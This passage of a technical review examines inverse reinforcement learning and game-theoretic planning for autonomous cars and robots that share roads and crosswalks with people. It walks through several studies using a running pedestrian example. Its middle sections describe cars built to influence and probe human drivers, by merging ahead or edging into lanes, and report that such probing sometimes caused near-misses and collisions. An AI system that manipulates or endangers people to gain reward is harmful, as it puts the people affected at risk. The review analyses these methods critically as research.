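Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of her odds of going, ln(q / (1 − q)), equals β times this advantage. Solving for C gives

C = [60 − ln(q / (1 − q)) / β] / p − 110.

For q = 60% the logarithm is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The result still depends on β and p, which the observer cannot see.

| β | Vehicle expected to go | Advantage of going | Inferred collision loss | Steps out if sure the vehicle is going |
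|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 8 points | about 150 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 20 points | about 89 | about 1 in 17 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 8 points | about 63 | about 1 in 285 |

A more erratic pedestrian needs a larger advantage from crossing before she crosses 60% of the time, so her loss from a collision must be smaller. Her loss must also be smaller if she crosses just as often while expecting more vehicles to keep driving. If the observer knows that she expects 20% of vehicles to keep driving but doesn't know β, any collision loss from 0 to almost 190 is consistent with her crossing 60% of the time.

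All three pedestrians behave identically in the meetings the observer recorded, but the last column shows that they behave very differently in front of a vehicle that is plainly not stopping. With the 10,000-point collision penalty, the vehicle should go only if the chance that the pedestrian steps out is below about 0.6%. The estimates in the first and third rows meet that condition, but the 6% estimate in the second row is ten times too high.

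More observations of the same kind would only measure the 60% more accurately. Observing her under different conditions helps more. If vehicles went only 10% of the time and she knew it, she would go in 85% of meetings with the values in the first row and in 69% with those in the second. Changing the partners she meets can provide similar variation. But her expectation p and her loss C enter the formula only through the product p(C + 110). If her loss is 63 and she always expects vehicles to go one and a half times as often as they really do, she behaves exactly like someone with accurate expectations and a loss of 150. This holds however often the vehicles go, as long as her own expectation stays below 100%. Only evidence about her beliefs, such as her answer when asked what she expects, can distinguish the two cases.

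GS-CIOC avoids the ambiguity by assumption. It includes β in the rewards. It also solves for both policies together, which assumes that each party knows how the other tends to act. If pedestrians at a crossing are too pessimistic about drivers, the method will attribute their caution to their rewards.

### Two ways of modelling how the parties coordinate

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues later compared two other assumptions about joint behaviour in games with two players and two options each. Their correlated-equilibrium estimator assumes that something like a traffic signal coordinates the players. In these games the set of correlated equilibria has at most five corners, each with an explicit formula, and the estimator searches for the reward weights and mixture of corners that best fit the data. Their logit estimator assumes instead that each player responds noisily to what the other did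 last time, and it fits the frequencies that this process would settle into.

The correlated-equilibrium estimator did best on data that matched its assumption. When a simulated signal coordinated drivers in the traffic simulator SUMO, the estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for an older method based on the same equilibrium. It fitted less well without a signal, so the researchers concentrated on the logit estimator. Two results show that rationality and reward can be confused. In the simplest game, the logit estimator's average error in the weights rose from 0.155 with 500 observations to 0.433 with 1,000, as its estimate of both players' rationality jumped from 0.5 to 2. With 2,000 observations, the error fell to 0.131. In the traffic without signals, fixing both drivers' rationality at 1 gave the same 72.6% accuracy as using the estimated values of 1 and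 3, although the estimated values matched the frequencies of joint actions more closely.

Both assumptions cause trouble at the crossing in our running example. Suppose the pedestrian goes first in 60% of meetings, the vehicle goes first in the rest, and they never collide. That pattern is a correlated equilibrium for every positive collision loss, because a pedestrian who trusts the signal never risks a collision. The vehicle therefore cannot infer how large the loss is from well-coordinated behaviour. Under the logit process, with β = 0.05 for both, vehicle and pedestrian would collide in about 24% of meetings, because after both have waited, each expects the other to wait again and goes, and after a collision both wait. No real crossing works like that, presumably because people watch each other as they approach and do not just respond to the previous meeting.

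*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja et al., 2025) keeps GS-CIOC's central idea of averaging over the other agents' policies but drops the quadratic approximation. Its method, MAMQL, trains a neural network for each agent to estimate the value of that agent's actions, averaged over what the others might do. Each agent then chooses noisily according to these values. Unlike GS-CIOC, the tested version of MAMQL must try out its policies in a simulator while it learns.

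One test used an intersection with four cars, each of which received 2 points for reaching its destination and lost 4 in a crash. MAMQL's cars earned 1.71 on average, nearly the same as the 1.72 of the simulated experts they learned from. A version that valued every combination of the cars' actions separately earned 0.31, and one that learned each car's reward in isolation earned −1.14. This is good evidence that averaging over the other cars' actions helps a program learn to drive among them. It is weaker evidence about how well the method learns rewards, because all four cars had the same kind of reward and the method did not have to tell a selfish driver from a considerate one.

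Moreover, Haynam and colleagues show that the values MAMQL learns constrain only averages of the reward over the other agents' actions. If a pedestrian expects the vehicle to go 20% of the time, rewards of −150 for a collision and 100 for a free crossing average 50, and so do rewards of −50 and 75. The averages alone therefore can't determine which pair is correct.

### Calibrating a game on recorded drivers

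All of these tests used simulated people. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C. It describes each driver by ten parameters, including a preferred speed, the importance of smooth acceleration, the weight on avoiding a predicted conflict with crossing traffic, and a delay in perceiving others. For any choice of parameters, an algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium by repeatedly solving a linear-quadratic version of the game, much as GS-CIOC does. An outer search then adjusts the parameters until the game produces trajectories that match the recorded ones. The method has no β because it aims to minimise the error in position, not to explain how much drivers vary.

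The fitted game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with an average error of 1.00 metre, compared with 1.46 metres for a SUMO model calibrated in the same way. The average error rose to 7.42 metres when the game was used to predict, from routes alone, the paths of 96 vehicles that the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

They also compared the game with the two simplifications that GS-CIOC was designed to replace. In one variant, each driver reacts to the others' predicted paths but assumes the others will not react in turn. In the other, all drivers minimise their total cost as a team. In cross-validation, the game was more accurate than these variants by 0.33 and 0.32 metres respectively. These gains are statistically significant but small compared with errors of several metres. Similarly, Neumeyer and colleagues found at their simulated intersection that leaving out the other side's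 reactions made predictions only modestly worse.

To check which parameters the recordings could determine, Khakpour and colleagues then varied each one and looked at whether the fit became worse. They could identify the weight on tracking a reference speed for every driver they examined, but could not identify the weight on avoiding conflicts for 71% of the 55 drivers who had a crossing partner. With the end point of the trip given, raising this second weight from 10 to 1,000 typically changed the position error by less than a centimetre, because recorded drivers seldom came close enough to a collision for the weight to matter.

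When the researchers simulated tighter conflicts than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. They reduced this to zero by choosing the conflict and steering weights to meet safety and comfort targets and by making the penalty for contact much steeper. Those weights are design decisions, so they do not measure how much the drivers in Washington wanted to avoid a crash.

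## A car that plans around a human driver's expected response

A car that knows another driver's reward still has to choose its own action, and that choice will affect what the driver does. Planners traditionally predicted where the driver would go and kept the car out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes a car defensive and hard for others to understand. For example, a car that wants to change lanes may wait for a gap in steady traffic even though a driver would brake if it started to move over. Their car includes the driver's expected reaction in its plan.

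### One optimisation inside another

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the method in full. The car learns the driver's reward before the two meet. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights to recordings of one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes.

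The car then plans a short time ahead. For each plan c of its own, it assumes that the driver will choose the best response,

d*(c) = the d that maximises R₂(c, d),

where R₂ is the driver's total reward. It then looks for

the c that maximises R₁(c, d*(c)),

where R₁ is the car's own total reward. It carries out only the first step of this plan before planning again from the new situation. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, describes the model as a leader–follower game. The leader commits to an action, and the follower does as well as it can given that action.

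Solving the driver's problem afresh for every possible plan would take too long, so the car calculates how a small change in its plan would shift the driver's best response. At the best response, the slope of R₂ with respect to d is zero, and it must still be zero after the car changes c. This gives

change in d* per unit of c = −(∂²R₂/∂d∂c) / (∂²R₂/∂d²).

In an invented example, the car moves c metres into the driver's lane and the driver chooses a speed d to maximise the reward −(d − 20)² − 4cd. The first term penalises departures from the driver's preferred speed of 20 metres per second, and the second penalises danger, which grows with both speed and intrusion. The formula gives −(−4)/(−2) = −2, so the driver slows by 2 metres per second for every metre the car moves over. If the car benefits when the driver slows down, the optimisation will make it edge into the lane, although nobody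 programmed it to.

In the running example, the vehicle is the leader at the crossing. If it goes, the pedestrian's best response is to wait, and the vehicle gets 100 points. If it waits, her best response is to go, and the vehicle gets 50. A vehicle that plans this way therefore always goes, choosing the one of the two pure equilibria that gives it more points.

### Making drivers slow down, move over or go first

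Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car received rewards for speed and for avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, it also received a reward for affecting the driver in a particular way.

- To slow the driver down, the car merged in front. Drivers then went significantly slower than in the control condition, where their speed kept rising.
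- To make the driver change lanes, the car straddled two lanes and left the third free. Drivers moved left or right according to which side the car's reward favoured.
- At an intersection, the car backed up slightly to get the driver to go first, and significantly more drivers did so.

All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But each of the ten drivers contributed many measurements, so the results are stronger evidence that the planner worked on these drivers than that it would work on drivers in general. The drivers reacted in the intended direction, but not exactly as predicted.

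The researchers chose these effects to test the method, but a car can also influence drivers when it is only trying to reach its own destination quickly. In a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues compare two ways a car might change lanes. If it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, it merges behind them, whereas a car that expects the driver to brake merges ahead. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that the second kind of planning is more efficient. The car gains some of that efficiency because the driver has to brake for it.

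### If the driver does not react

Merging ahead of the driver is safe only if the driver brakes. In the invented example, the car moves two metres over, predicting that the driver will slow from 20 to 16 metres per second. If the driver cares only a quarter as much about the danger, the driver slows only to 19, and a driver looking at a phone stays at 20.

The crossing shows why a larger collision penalty does not solve this problem. Raising the vehicle's penalty from 100 to 10,000 points leaves its plan unchanged, because it is certain that the pedestrian will wait and so never expects a collision. Now suppose that she fails to react, and keeps walking, with probability ε. With the larger penalty, going is worth

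100(1 − ε) − 10,000ε = 100 − 10,100ε,

while waiting is worth 50. Going is better only when ε is below about 0.5%, or one pedestrian in 200. A noisily rational pedestrian with β = 0.02 and the payoffs in the running table would step out in front of a vehicle that was plainly going about 1.8% of the time, which is already too often. Sadigh's planner uses noisy rationality to learn the driver's reward but plans around only the most probable response. The dissertation names planning with a range of responses as an important next step.

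Sadigh also searched for the smallest error in the driver model that could make a plan unsafe. The size of the error is δ, the most that a driver's total reward for any trajectory can differ from the learned one. In a simulated lane change, the search found dangerous driver actions once δ reached 0.11, but at an intersection 0.025 was enough. To estimate the actual error, Sadigh asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times and set δ at 0.1 from the answers. With δ at 0.1, the lane change was narrowly safe and the intersection was not. The search finds the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often drivers would behave this way.

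### Objections to the leader's assumptions

Muench and colleagues object that this approach infers the driver's reward as if the other agents did not react. That was true of the other cars in Sadigh's recordings, which followed fixed routes. But a driver has no reason to creep forward to make such a car yield, so the recordings cannot show how drivers try to influence others. The planner also leaves out this influence, because it assumes the driver takes the car's plan as given. In tests by Neumeyer and colleagues, ignoring reactions did the most harm when one agent was leading another, so the objection matters most for assertive drivers, who may try to make the car brake.

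Their other objection is that a driver can respond to the car's plan only if she knows it, so taking turns in this way assumes that the car announces each action before she chooses hers. Sadigh argues that the planning horizon is short enough for drivers to extrapolate what the car will do. This is plausible when a car drifts steadily sideways, but less so when it brakes without warning.

In the earlier crossing example, the pedestrian expects 20% of vehicles to go and cannot tell what this one is doing, and she steps out in about 60% of meetings. The leader's model puts that probability at zero. The car can make her wait by going first only if she can see that it is going in time to change her mind.

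### Edging forward to find out who is paying attention

Different drivers react differently, so a car could first find out what kind of driver it is dealing with. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a car that provokes a reaction for this purpose. It keeps a belief about the driver's type and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the driver's actions. Its reward for each step is

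entropy of the old belief − entropy of the new belief + λ × reward for its ordinary goals.

Entropy here measures uncertainty about the driver's type, so the best probe is an action that different types respond to differently. The λ here is a weight on safety and progress, not the altruism weight.

Suppose the car considers attentive and distracted drivers equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it keeps its lane, both kinds drive on and it learns nothing. If it edges over, attentive drivers slow 90% of the time and distracted ones 20%. Seeing the driver slow raises the probability of an attentive driver to 82%, and seeing no change lowers it to 11%. On average, 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain, so edging over gains 0.4 bits.

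Passive observation can be misleading. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car estimates how fast a human driver wants to travel. If the car does nothing to provoke a reaction, it estimates that the driver wants to go only as fast as the car itself.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their version with eight drivers aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car probed drivers by edging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Over all the runs, with and without probing, the car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing moved the estimate significantly further in the right direction for both groups. When a driver seemed distracted, the car returned to its lane,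 braked less or backed out of the intersection.

But the car had to choose between only two driver models. The researchers created the distracted one by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward. A driver absorbed in a phone game wants to avoid a collision as much as before, but she hasn't seen the car. The model represents her lack of information as a lack of concern about collisions. It also assumes that a driver's type stays fixed, so the car could misjudge her as soon as she looks up.

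### The risk to the person probed

Probing is both most useful and most dangerous when the car does not know whether the driver will react. In the dissertation, Sadigh reports that during the experiments the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even collided with it, because the reward for its ordinary goals was not enough to prevent this.

To see who benefits in the running example, suppose that 10% of pedestrians are unaware of the vehicle and will keep walking whatever it does. The vehicle can creep forward to find out whether a pedestrian is aware of it, and go if she stops. If she is unaware, it brakes and lets her pass, but hits her 1% of the time. In a collision, the vehicle loses 10,000 points and the pedestrian loses 150, as before.

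| Vehicle's plan | Vehicle's average | Pedestrian's average | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 50 | 100 | none |
| Go without probing | −910 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| Probe, then decide | 85 | 55 | 1 in 1,000 |

Probing is better for both the vehicle and the pedestrian than going blindly. But without the option to probe, a vehicle with these payoffs would yield, and the vehicle gains 35 points by probing instead of yielding, while the pedestrian loses 45. The vehicle would still prefer to probe if it hit unaware pedestrians 4% of the time. A vehicle that weighted both rewards equally would never probe here, because the two parties receive 150 points in total whoever goes first, and probing only adds the chance of a collision.

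Some probes are much less risky. In another of Sadigh's simulations, the car had to infer whether a driver beside it wanted to merge. It slowed and shifted away to make room, and the driver merged sooner than with a car that only observed. A vehicle at the crossing could similarly slow early and see whether the pedestrian starts to walk. That would show whether she wants to go first, but not whether she would notice a vehicle that failed to stop.

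Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed. They point out that probing may change what it is meant to measure, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

### What later work changed

These early experiments used one car and one driver in a simple simulator, and they do not show how today's automated cars behave. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) extended the idea to whole lanes of traffic, using autonomous cars to guide human drivers into arrangements that use the road better. To keep the calculation manageable, each car's planning accounted for its influence on only one driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. The paper acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the driver. In the same year, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that game-theoretic planning was making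 cars more aggressive and proposed adding a courtesy term to the car's reward.

Recent research still assumes that a car's actions shape the behaviour it observes. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends probing from individuals to groups. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, applies a similar idea to the person inside the car. Earlier findings about attention and trust depend on how researchers elicited the behaviour, so they may not carry over to a car that can ask its driver questions and adapt to the answers.

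Newer models of traffic interaction often have no leader. Neither the method of Haynam and colleagues (2025) nor the game that Khakpour and colleagues (2026) fitted to real intersections assumes that one driver sees the other's move before choosing. A planner built on either would still need to know how strongly a driver will act to avoid a collision, which mostly could not be determined from the Washington recordings. Closer encounters would reveal more, but a car that deliberately created them would endanger the drivers involved.

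## A robot that learns a human's reward while sharing a crosswalk

Sadigh's car learned a driver's reward from recordings, which cannot show how a person behaves around a machine that keeps adapting to her. Mao and colleagues address this with a method called BISIRL (Bi-level Interactive Scenarios Inverse Reinforcement Learning). In their traffic example, a robot and a human meet repeatedly at a crosswalk. After each batch of meetings, the robot revises its estimate of what the human wants and changes its behaviour, which changes what it observes in the next batch.

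Kleine Büning and colleagues had already used the name "interactive IRL" for this kind of learning, but their learner and human share one reward. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2018) allowed the rewards to differ, but its learner only watches. In BISIRL, the learner takes part in the interaction, and the two rewards can relate in any way.

### One learning problem inside another

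The robot can look up its own reward for any state and pair of actions, and it can see everything both parties do, but it does not know the human's reward. BISIRL gives it two adjustable reward models, one for the human with parameters θₕ and one for the robot with parameters θᵣ. For any values of these parameters, a multi-agent reinforcement learning program computes a joint policy π(θᵣ, θₕ), which describes how both would act in a Markov game with those rewards.

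At the lower level, the robot estimates the human's reward. It keeps θᵣ fixed and plays its part of the joint policy for a batch of meetings, while the human acts on her true reward. It then looks for

θₕ*(θᵣ) = the θₕ that minimises L(θᵣ, θₕ),

where

L = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions) + ½ρ|θₕ|².

Without the last term, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the θₕ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The last term, in which ρ is a small constant (λ in the original notation), favours small parameters where the evidence is weak.

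At the upper level, the robot adjusts its own model. It looks for

the θᵣ that maximises its true reward, on average, under π(θᵣ, θₕ*(θᵣ)).

Each candidate θᵣ has its own best-fitting θₕ, so one optimisation sits inside the other.

Suppose the vehicle in the running example starts by waiting in every meeting. The pedestrian steps out each time, and the lower level finds payoffs for her that make stepping out likely. The vehicle then calculates whether a change in θᵣ, such as a larger modelled reward for passing first, would raise its average above the 50 points it gets by yielding. If so, it goes slightly more often in the next batch, the pedestrian responds, and the vehicle fits her reward again.

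### Why the robot models a reward it already knows

Mao and colleagues reject training the robot by ordinary reinforcement learning on the rewards it receives, because the robot also needs a model of the human that fits its own behaviour. Suppose a vehicle learned to go during a period when pedestrians waited, and fitted its model of pedestrians during a period when vehicles waited. The learned behaviour and the model would each look sensible alone, but together they predict a collision at every meeting, because both parties always go. Computing the robot's and the human's policies from one game avoids this, since each policy then takes the other into account.

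That is a good reason to use a single game, but it does not explain why the robot's reward should be adjustable. The robot could use its known reward and fit only the human's. When θᵣ is adjustable, nothing keeps it close to the robot's true reward. The upper level favours whichever θᵣ earns the most, even if the robot then acts as though delays mattered more, or collisions less, than they do in its true reward. Mao and colleagues did not test a version with the known reward fixed, so their experiments do not show whether adjusting θᵣ helps.

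### Adjusting both models by their slopes

To fit the human's reward, the robot repeatedly changes θₕ in the direction that lowers L fastest. If the modelled reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of L for each weight is

(feature's average total in the model's predictions) − (its average total in the recorded meetings) + ρ × weight.

The pedestrian's reward might have two features, whether she crosses first and whether there is a collision. If an early model predicts that she crosses first in 20% of meetings, but she does so in 60%, the robot raises the weight on crossing first. If the model predicts no collisions and none occur, only the last term changes the collision weight, pulling it towards zero. If a later model predicts collisions in 8% of meetings but only 1% end in one, the robot makes the collision weight more negative.

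Changing θᵣ is harder because it affects the robot's score in two ways. It changes the joint policy directly, and it also changes the best-fitting θₕ, which changes the joint policy again. Let f be the robot's expected reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The slope that includes both effects, called the hypergradient, is

∂f/∂θᵣ − (∂²L/∂θᵣ∂θₕ) (∂²L/∂θₕ²)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θₕ.

As an invented example, suppose the robot and the human have one parameter each, ∂f/∂θᵣ is −3, ∂f/∂θₕ is 4, the mixed second derivative of L is 1, and the second derivative of L in θₕ is 2. Raising θᵣ by one unit then lowers the best-fitting θₕ by half a unit, so the hypergradient is −3 − ½ × 4 = −5. A robot that ignored the change in its estimate of the human would calculate a slope of −3. Sadigh's car used the same reasoning to calculate how a driver's best response would change with the car's plan, but here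 the fitted reward changes.

Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, analysed a general method of this form, with an inner and an outer loop. Like their method, BISIRL takes only a few steps toward fitting θₕ before each change to θᵣ, starting from the previous round's estimate. Under the schedule in Mao and colleagues' convergence proof, the robot takes one fitting step in each of the first 16 rounds, then two in each round up to the 256th.

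BISIRL's hypergradient does not account for how changing θᵣ would change the data. With a different θᵣ, the robot would behave differently and the human would react, so the recorded meetings would be different, but the formulas treat the latest batch as fixed. The robot observes the new reactions in the next round but does not anticipate them when deciding how to change θᵣ. It also does not choose behaviour to learn more about the human, unlike the door-opening learner of Kleine Büning and colleagues, which can.

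### Random perturbations in place of exact second derivatives

The second derivatives in the hypergradient take a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues find that the work grows with the square of the number of time steps, so an encounter twice as long takes four times the work. They instead estimate the derivatives with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), for which the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

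*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) explains how to estimate the slopes of a function for all its parameters with two measurements in total. Changing one parameter at a time takes two measurements per parameter. The method, SPSA, moves all the parameters at once, each in a random direction, then moves them all the opposite way and compares the results. Suppose a function has two parameters with slopes of 3 and −1. If both parameters rise together, the function changes by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit, and SPSA estimates both slopes as 2. If the first rises while the second falls, the function changes by 3 + 1 = 4 per unit, and the estimates are 4 and −4. Each pair of estimates is wrong, but the two pairs average to the true slopes, 3 and −1.

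Spall reports that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA is as accurate after a given number of steps as changing one parameter at a time. Because SPSA needs fewer measurements per step, it can save a lot of time when measurements are slow. Timing the traffic signals across a road network, for example, requires measuring real traffic, and Spall estimates that changing all the signals together shortens the search from years or decades to several months. In BISIRL, the robot has to compute a new joint policy by reinforcement learning for each measurement. With 50 parameters, SPSA needs two such policies per step, compared with 100 for the one-at-a-time method.

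The robot must invert an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Mao and colleagues argue that a suitable choice of perturbation keeps this estimate invertible. But in their formula, a single perturbation produces a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, and a matrix like that has no inverse if it has more than one row. A working program could average over several perturbations or add a small constant to the diagonal, but the printed formula includes neither step.

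### What the convergence theorem covers

Mao and colleagues prove that BISIRL converges at a rate of O(1/√K), where K is the number of rounds, meaning that the squared length of the hypergradient, averaged over all rounds, is at most a constant divided by √K. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. Halving the length of the hypergradient can take 16 times as many rounds, for example 1,600 instead of 100. Ghadimi and Wang obtained the same rate for noisy problems of this kind, so by this measure the random perturbations do not slow learning.

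A small hypergradient means that no slight change in θᵣ would improve the robot's score much. The robot may have found the best θᵣ, or it may have reached only a local optimum or a plateau. The bound does not limit the number of collisions during or after learning.

A corollary addresses behaviour more directly. If the human's reward is a weighted sum of features, the learned human policy's expected reward approaches the true policy's at a rate of one over the fourth root of K. But an average reward can hide rare accidents. In the running table, a pedestrian who is hit instead of crossing first loses 250 points. A one-point drop in her average could come from a slight delay in every meeting or from one extra collision in every 250 meetings.

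For the guarantee to hold, Ghadimi and Wang also require the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning that L curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point. Mao and colleagues treat the likelihood part of L as convex, which is reasonable when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their smoothness assumption alone would also allow neural networks, but the likelihood part is generally not convex for those.

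A more serious concern is that the joint policy in the proofs makes the probability of a pair of actions depend on the *sum* of the two modelled rewards, although the problem has two separate rewards. This is the single-brain assumption that GS-CIOC was designed to avoid. In the running table, the sums are −250 if both go, 150 if either goes alone and 80 if both wait. With β = 0.05, the vehicle goes alone in about 49% of meetings, the pedestrian goes alone in another 49%, and they collide about once in a billion meetings. This pattern is possible only if something coordinates the two choices. If each party independently went 49% of the time, they would collide in about 24% of meetings. The real figure would be lower because people at a crosswalk can watch each other and adjust over several steps, but the proofs don't address how they settle who goes first.

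Using the sum can also make the hypergradient small, however good or bad the policy is. Suppose both reward models use the same features and the vehicle's modelled collision loss rises from 100 to 200. The best-fitting loss for the pedestrian then falls from 150 to 50, which keeps the sum at −250. The joint policy stays the same, so the lower level has undone the change made at the upper level. Only the ρ term prevents complete cancellation. With ρ = 0.01 and a curvature of 1 from the data, about 1% of the direct slope remains. Reward models with different features, such as separate destinations, would cancel less completely.

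The proofs also define f with the robot's modelled reward, although the problem statement uses its true reward. A robot scored by its modelled reward could improve its score by changing what it counts as a reward. In the experiments, Mao and colleagues computed the policies by multi-agent reinforcement learning and scored them with the true rewards. The experimental results may therefore be better than the proofs suggest, but for the same reason the proofs do little to support them.

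### The simulated crosswalk

The crosswalk is a flat square about one unit wide. The robot starts at the bottom and heads for a goal at the centre of the top edge, while the human starts at the right and heads for one at the centre of the left edge, so their direct paths cross near the middle. Each goal is a circle with a radius of 0.05. At every step, both choose a horizontal and a vertical speed of up to 0.1, so the human needs nine or ten steps at full speed. Their starting positions vary from one meeting to the next. Both want to arrive quickly, and both receive a penalty if they come closer than a set distance, which counts as a collision.

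Mao and colleagues compared BISIRL with four other methods. None of these fits the problem exactly, so they changed what each method was given.

- *Full information* uses multi-agent reinforcement learning with both true rewards.
- *MA-IRL*, a multi-agent form of IRL, learns from recordings of a robot and a human who both act on their true rewards.
- *CIRL* assumes that the robot and the human have the same reward. Despite the name, it follows the method of Kleine Büning and colleagues and not the original CIRL game.
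- *ML-IRL*, or maximum-likelihood IRL, learns from recordings of a human meeting a robot that still has its initial, random reward.

The table gives each party's final total reward, with the standard deviation over ten runs. Higher, meaning less negative, is better.

| Method | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | −20.22 ± 3.34 | −12.98 ± 4.78 |
| MA-IRL | −20.63 ± 1.07 | −13.52 ± 2.57 |
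| BISIRL | −21.09 ± 1.87 | −13.16 ± 1.03 |
| CIRL | −54.20 ± 4.61 | −38.09 ± 0.13 |
| ML-IRL | −101.45 ± 21.22 | −41.40 ± 2.85 |

BISIRL's robot scored 0.87 points below the robot with full information. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2 points, so the two robots could be equally good. BISIRL reached its score without being given the human's reward or recordings of a competent robot. Its lead over CIRL and ML-IRL is far too large to be due to chance.

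The collision rate and the goal rate, which counts only meetings in which both parties arrive, gave the same ranking. After about 100 rounds, BISIRL and MA-IRL had high goal rates and low collision rates, close to the results with full information. CIRL and ML-IRL did worse on both measures. Mao and colleagues plot these rates as curves and give no final percentages, so it is hard to tell whether the collision rates would be low enough for a real street.

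The two weak results mainly show that a false assumption or unsuitable data can ruin a method's performance. A robot that assumes it shares the human's reward has no destination of its own, so it was bound to do badly in a test that rewards it for reaching one. ML-IRL had to learn from a human's reactions to a robot that moved more or less at random. A more demanding comparison would have been with a method that used the robot's known reward and fitted only the human's from new encounters.

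Mao and colleagues interpret the low collision rate as evidence that the robot learned to respect the human's right of way. But the rewards they describe penalise collisions and contain no separate term for yielding. There would also be no collisions if the robot always rushed through first and the human always let it, which is one of the two pure equilibria in the running example. Testing whether the robot yields would require counting how often the human crosses first when both arrive together.

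### Collisions during learning

Collisions rose and then fell as the robot learned. At first, with random reward models, the robot and the human wandered and seldom met. As the models improved, both headed more directly for their goals and collided more often. Collisions fell later, as the learned rewards gave more weight to avoiding them.

The formula for the slope of L suggests why the robot learns about goals first. Every meeting contains evidence about where the human is heading, but the weight on collisions changes only when the model predicts more or fewer collisions than occurred. While both parties wander, the model predicts few collisions and few occur, so the weight hardly changes. Once the model predicts that they will walk straight at each other, it also predicts collisions that a real person would avoid, and the robot can learn from the difference. For the same reason, the recordings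 from Washington revealed little about how much drivers wanted to avoid a collision.

The published curve comes from pairing the robot's policy with its *model* of the human, so it does not include collisions with the simulated human herself. But BISIRL uses the robot's half of the same policy to collect the next batch of meetings, so a robot that learned this way on a street could go through a dangerous phase with real people. If, to invent an example, each round had 50 meetings and 3% of those in rounds 21 to 60 ended in a collision, the robot would hit 60 people in those 2,000 meetings, even if it hardly ever hit anyone by round 100.

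Developers could avoid much of this by letting the robot learn in a simulator first, though the simulated pedestrians would then need a reward from somewhere else. They could also start with a cautious robot, but one that always stopped would learn nothing about how pedestrians respond to a moving vehicle. The robot can learn that people avoid collisions without hitting anyone, because a false prediction is enough. In principle, it could make such predictions while driving more carefully than its current model recommends. BISIRL as published does not separate prediction from driving, because the robot acts on the same policy that it is testing.

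Even after learning, the robot avoids collisions only because they reduce its reward. As in the running example, a larger penalty lowers the collision risk the robot will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Liu and Zhu, who also helped develop BISIRL, had earlier estimated constraints separately from rewards in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*. BISIRL has no such constraints, so anyone who wanted a hard safety limit would have to add one.

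### How a wrong model can beat full information

Mao and colleagues tested BISIRL in three other simulated environments. In one, based on the video game StarCraft II, two allied units fight a stronger enemy, and one must learn the reward that both share. BISIRL scored 18.87, against 19.01 with full information and 17.56 for ML-IRL. CIRL would be expected to do well here because its assumption of a shared reward is true, and it scored 18.94. In another environment, a defender protects a network of eight computers from an attacker whose reward it does not know. BISIRL scored −17.38, against −16.96 with full information, −20.13 for ML-IRL and −21.68 for CIRL.

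The third, a particle environment, gave a stranger result. Two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary has to work it out. The two agents count as one learner, and their reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the nearer agent's distance. The adversary loses reward according to its distance from its target. If both targets are the same landmark, as the description of the game implies, the total distances can be calculated from the rewards.

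| Method | Agents' reward | Adversary's reward | Nearer agent's distance | Adversary's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 5.03 | −18.91 | 13.88 | 18.91 |
| BISIRL | 4.84 | −19.53 | 14.69 | 19.53 |
| CIRL | 7.59 | −13.05 | 5.46 | 13.05 |
| ML-IRL | 13.09 | −22.19 | 9.10 | 22.19 |

The agents earned more with CIRL and ML-IRL than with full information, which Mao and colleagues describe as the best achievable performance. The researchers still count both methods as failures here because their scores did not approach those with full information.

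The scoring explains how this can happen. For each method, they computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards, played them against each other, and added up the true rewards. The agents therefore faced an adversary whose policy came from the learned rewards rather than from its true reward. If the learned rewards are wrong, that adversary may be easier to beat. Under ML-IRL, the adversary ended up further from the target than a fully informed one would, and the agents came closer.

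Both sides did better under CIRL than with full information. This was possible because the game is not zero-sum, as the agents' own distance from the target counts only in their reward. The agents came so much closer to the target that they gained overall, even though the adversary came closer too. The agents may have come closer because they believed everyone shared their aim, so they had no need to hide the target by staying away from it.

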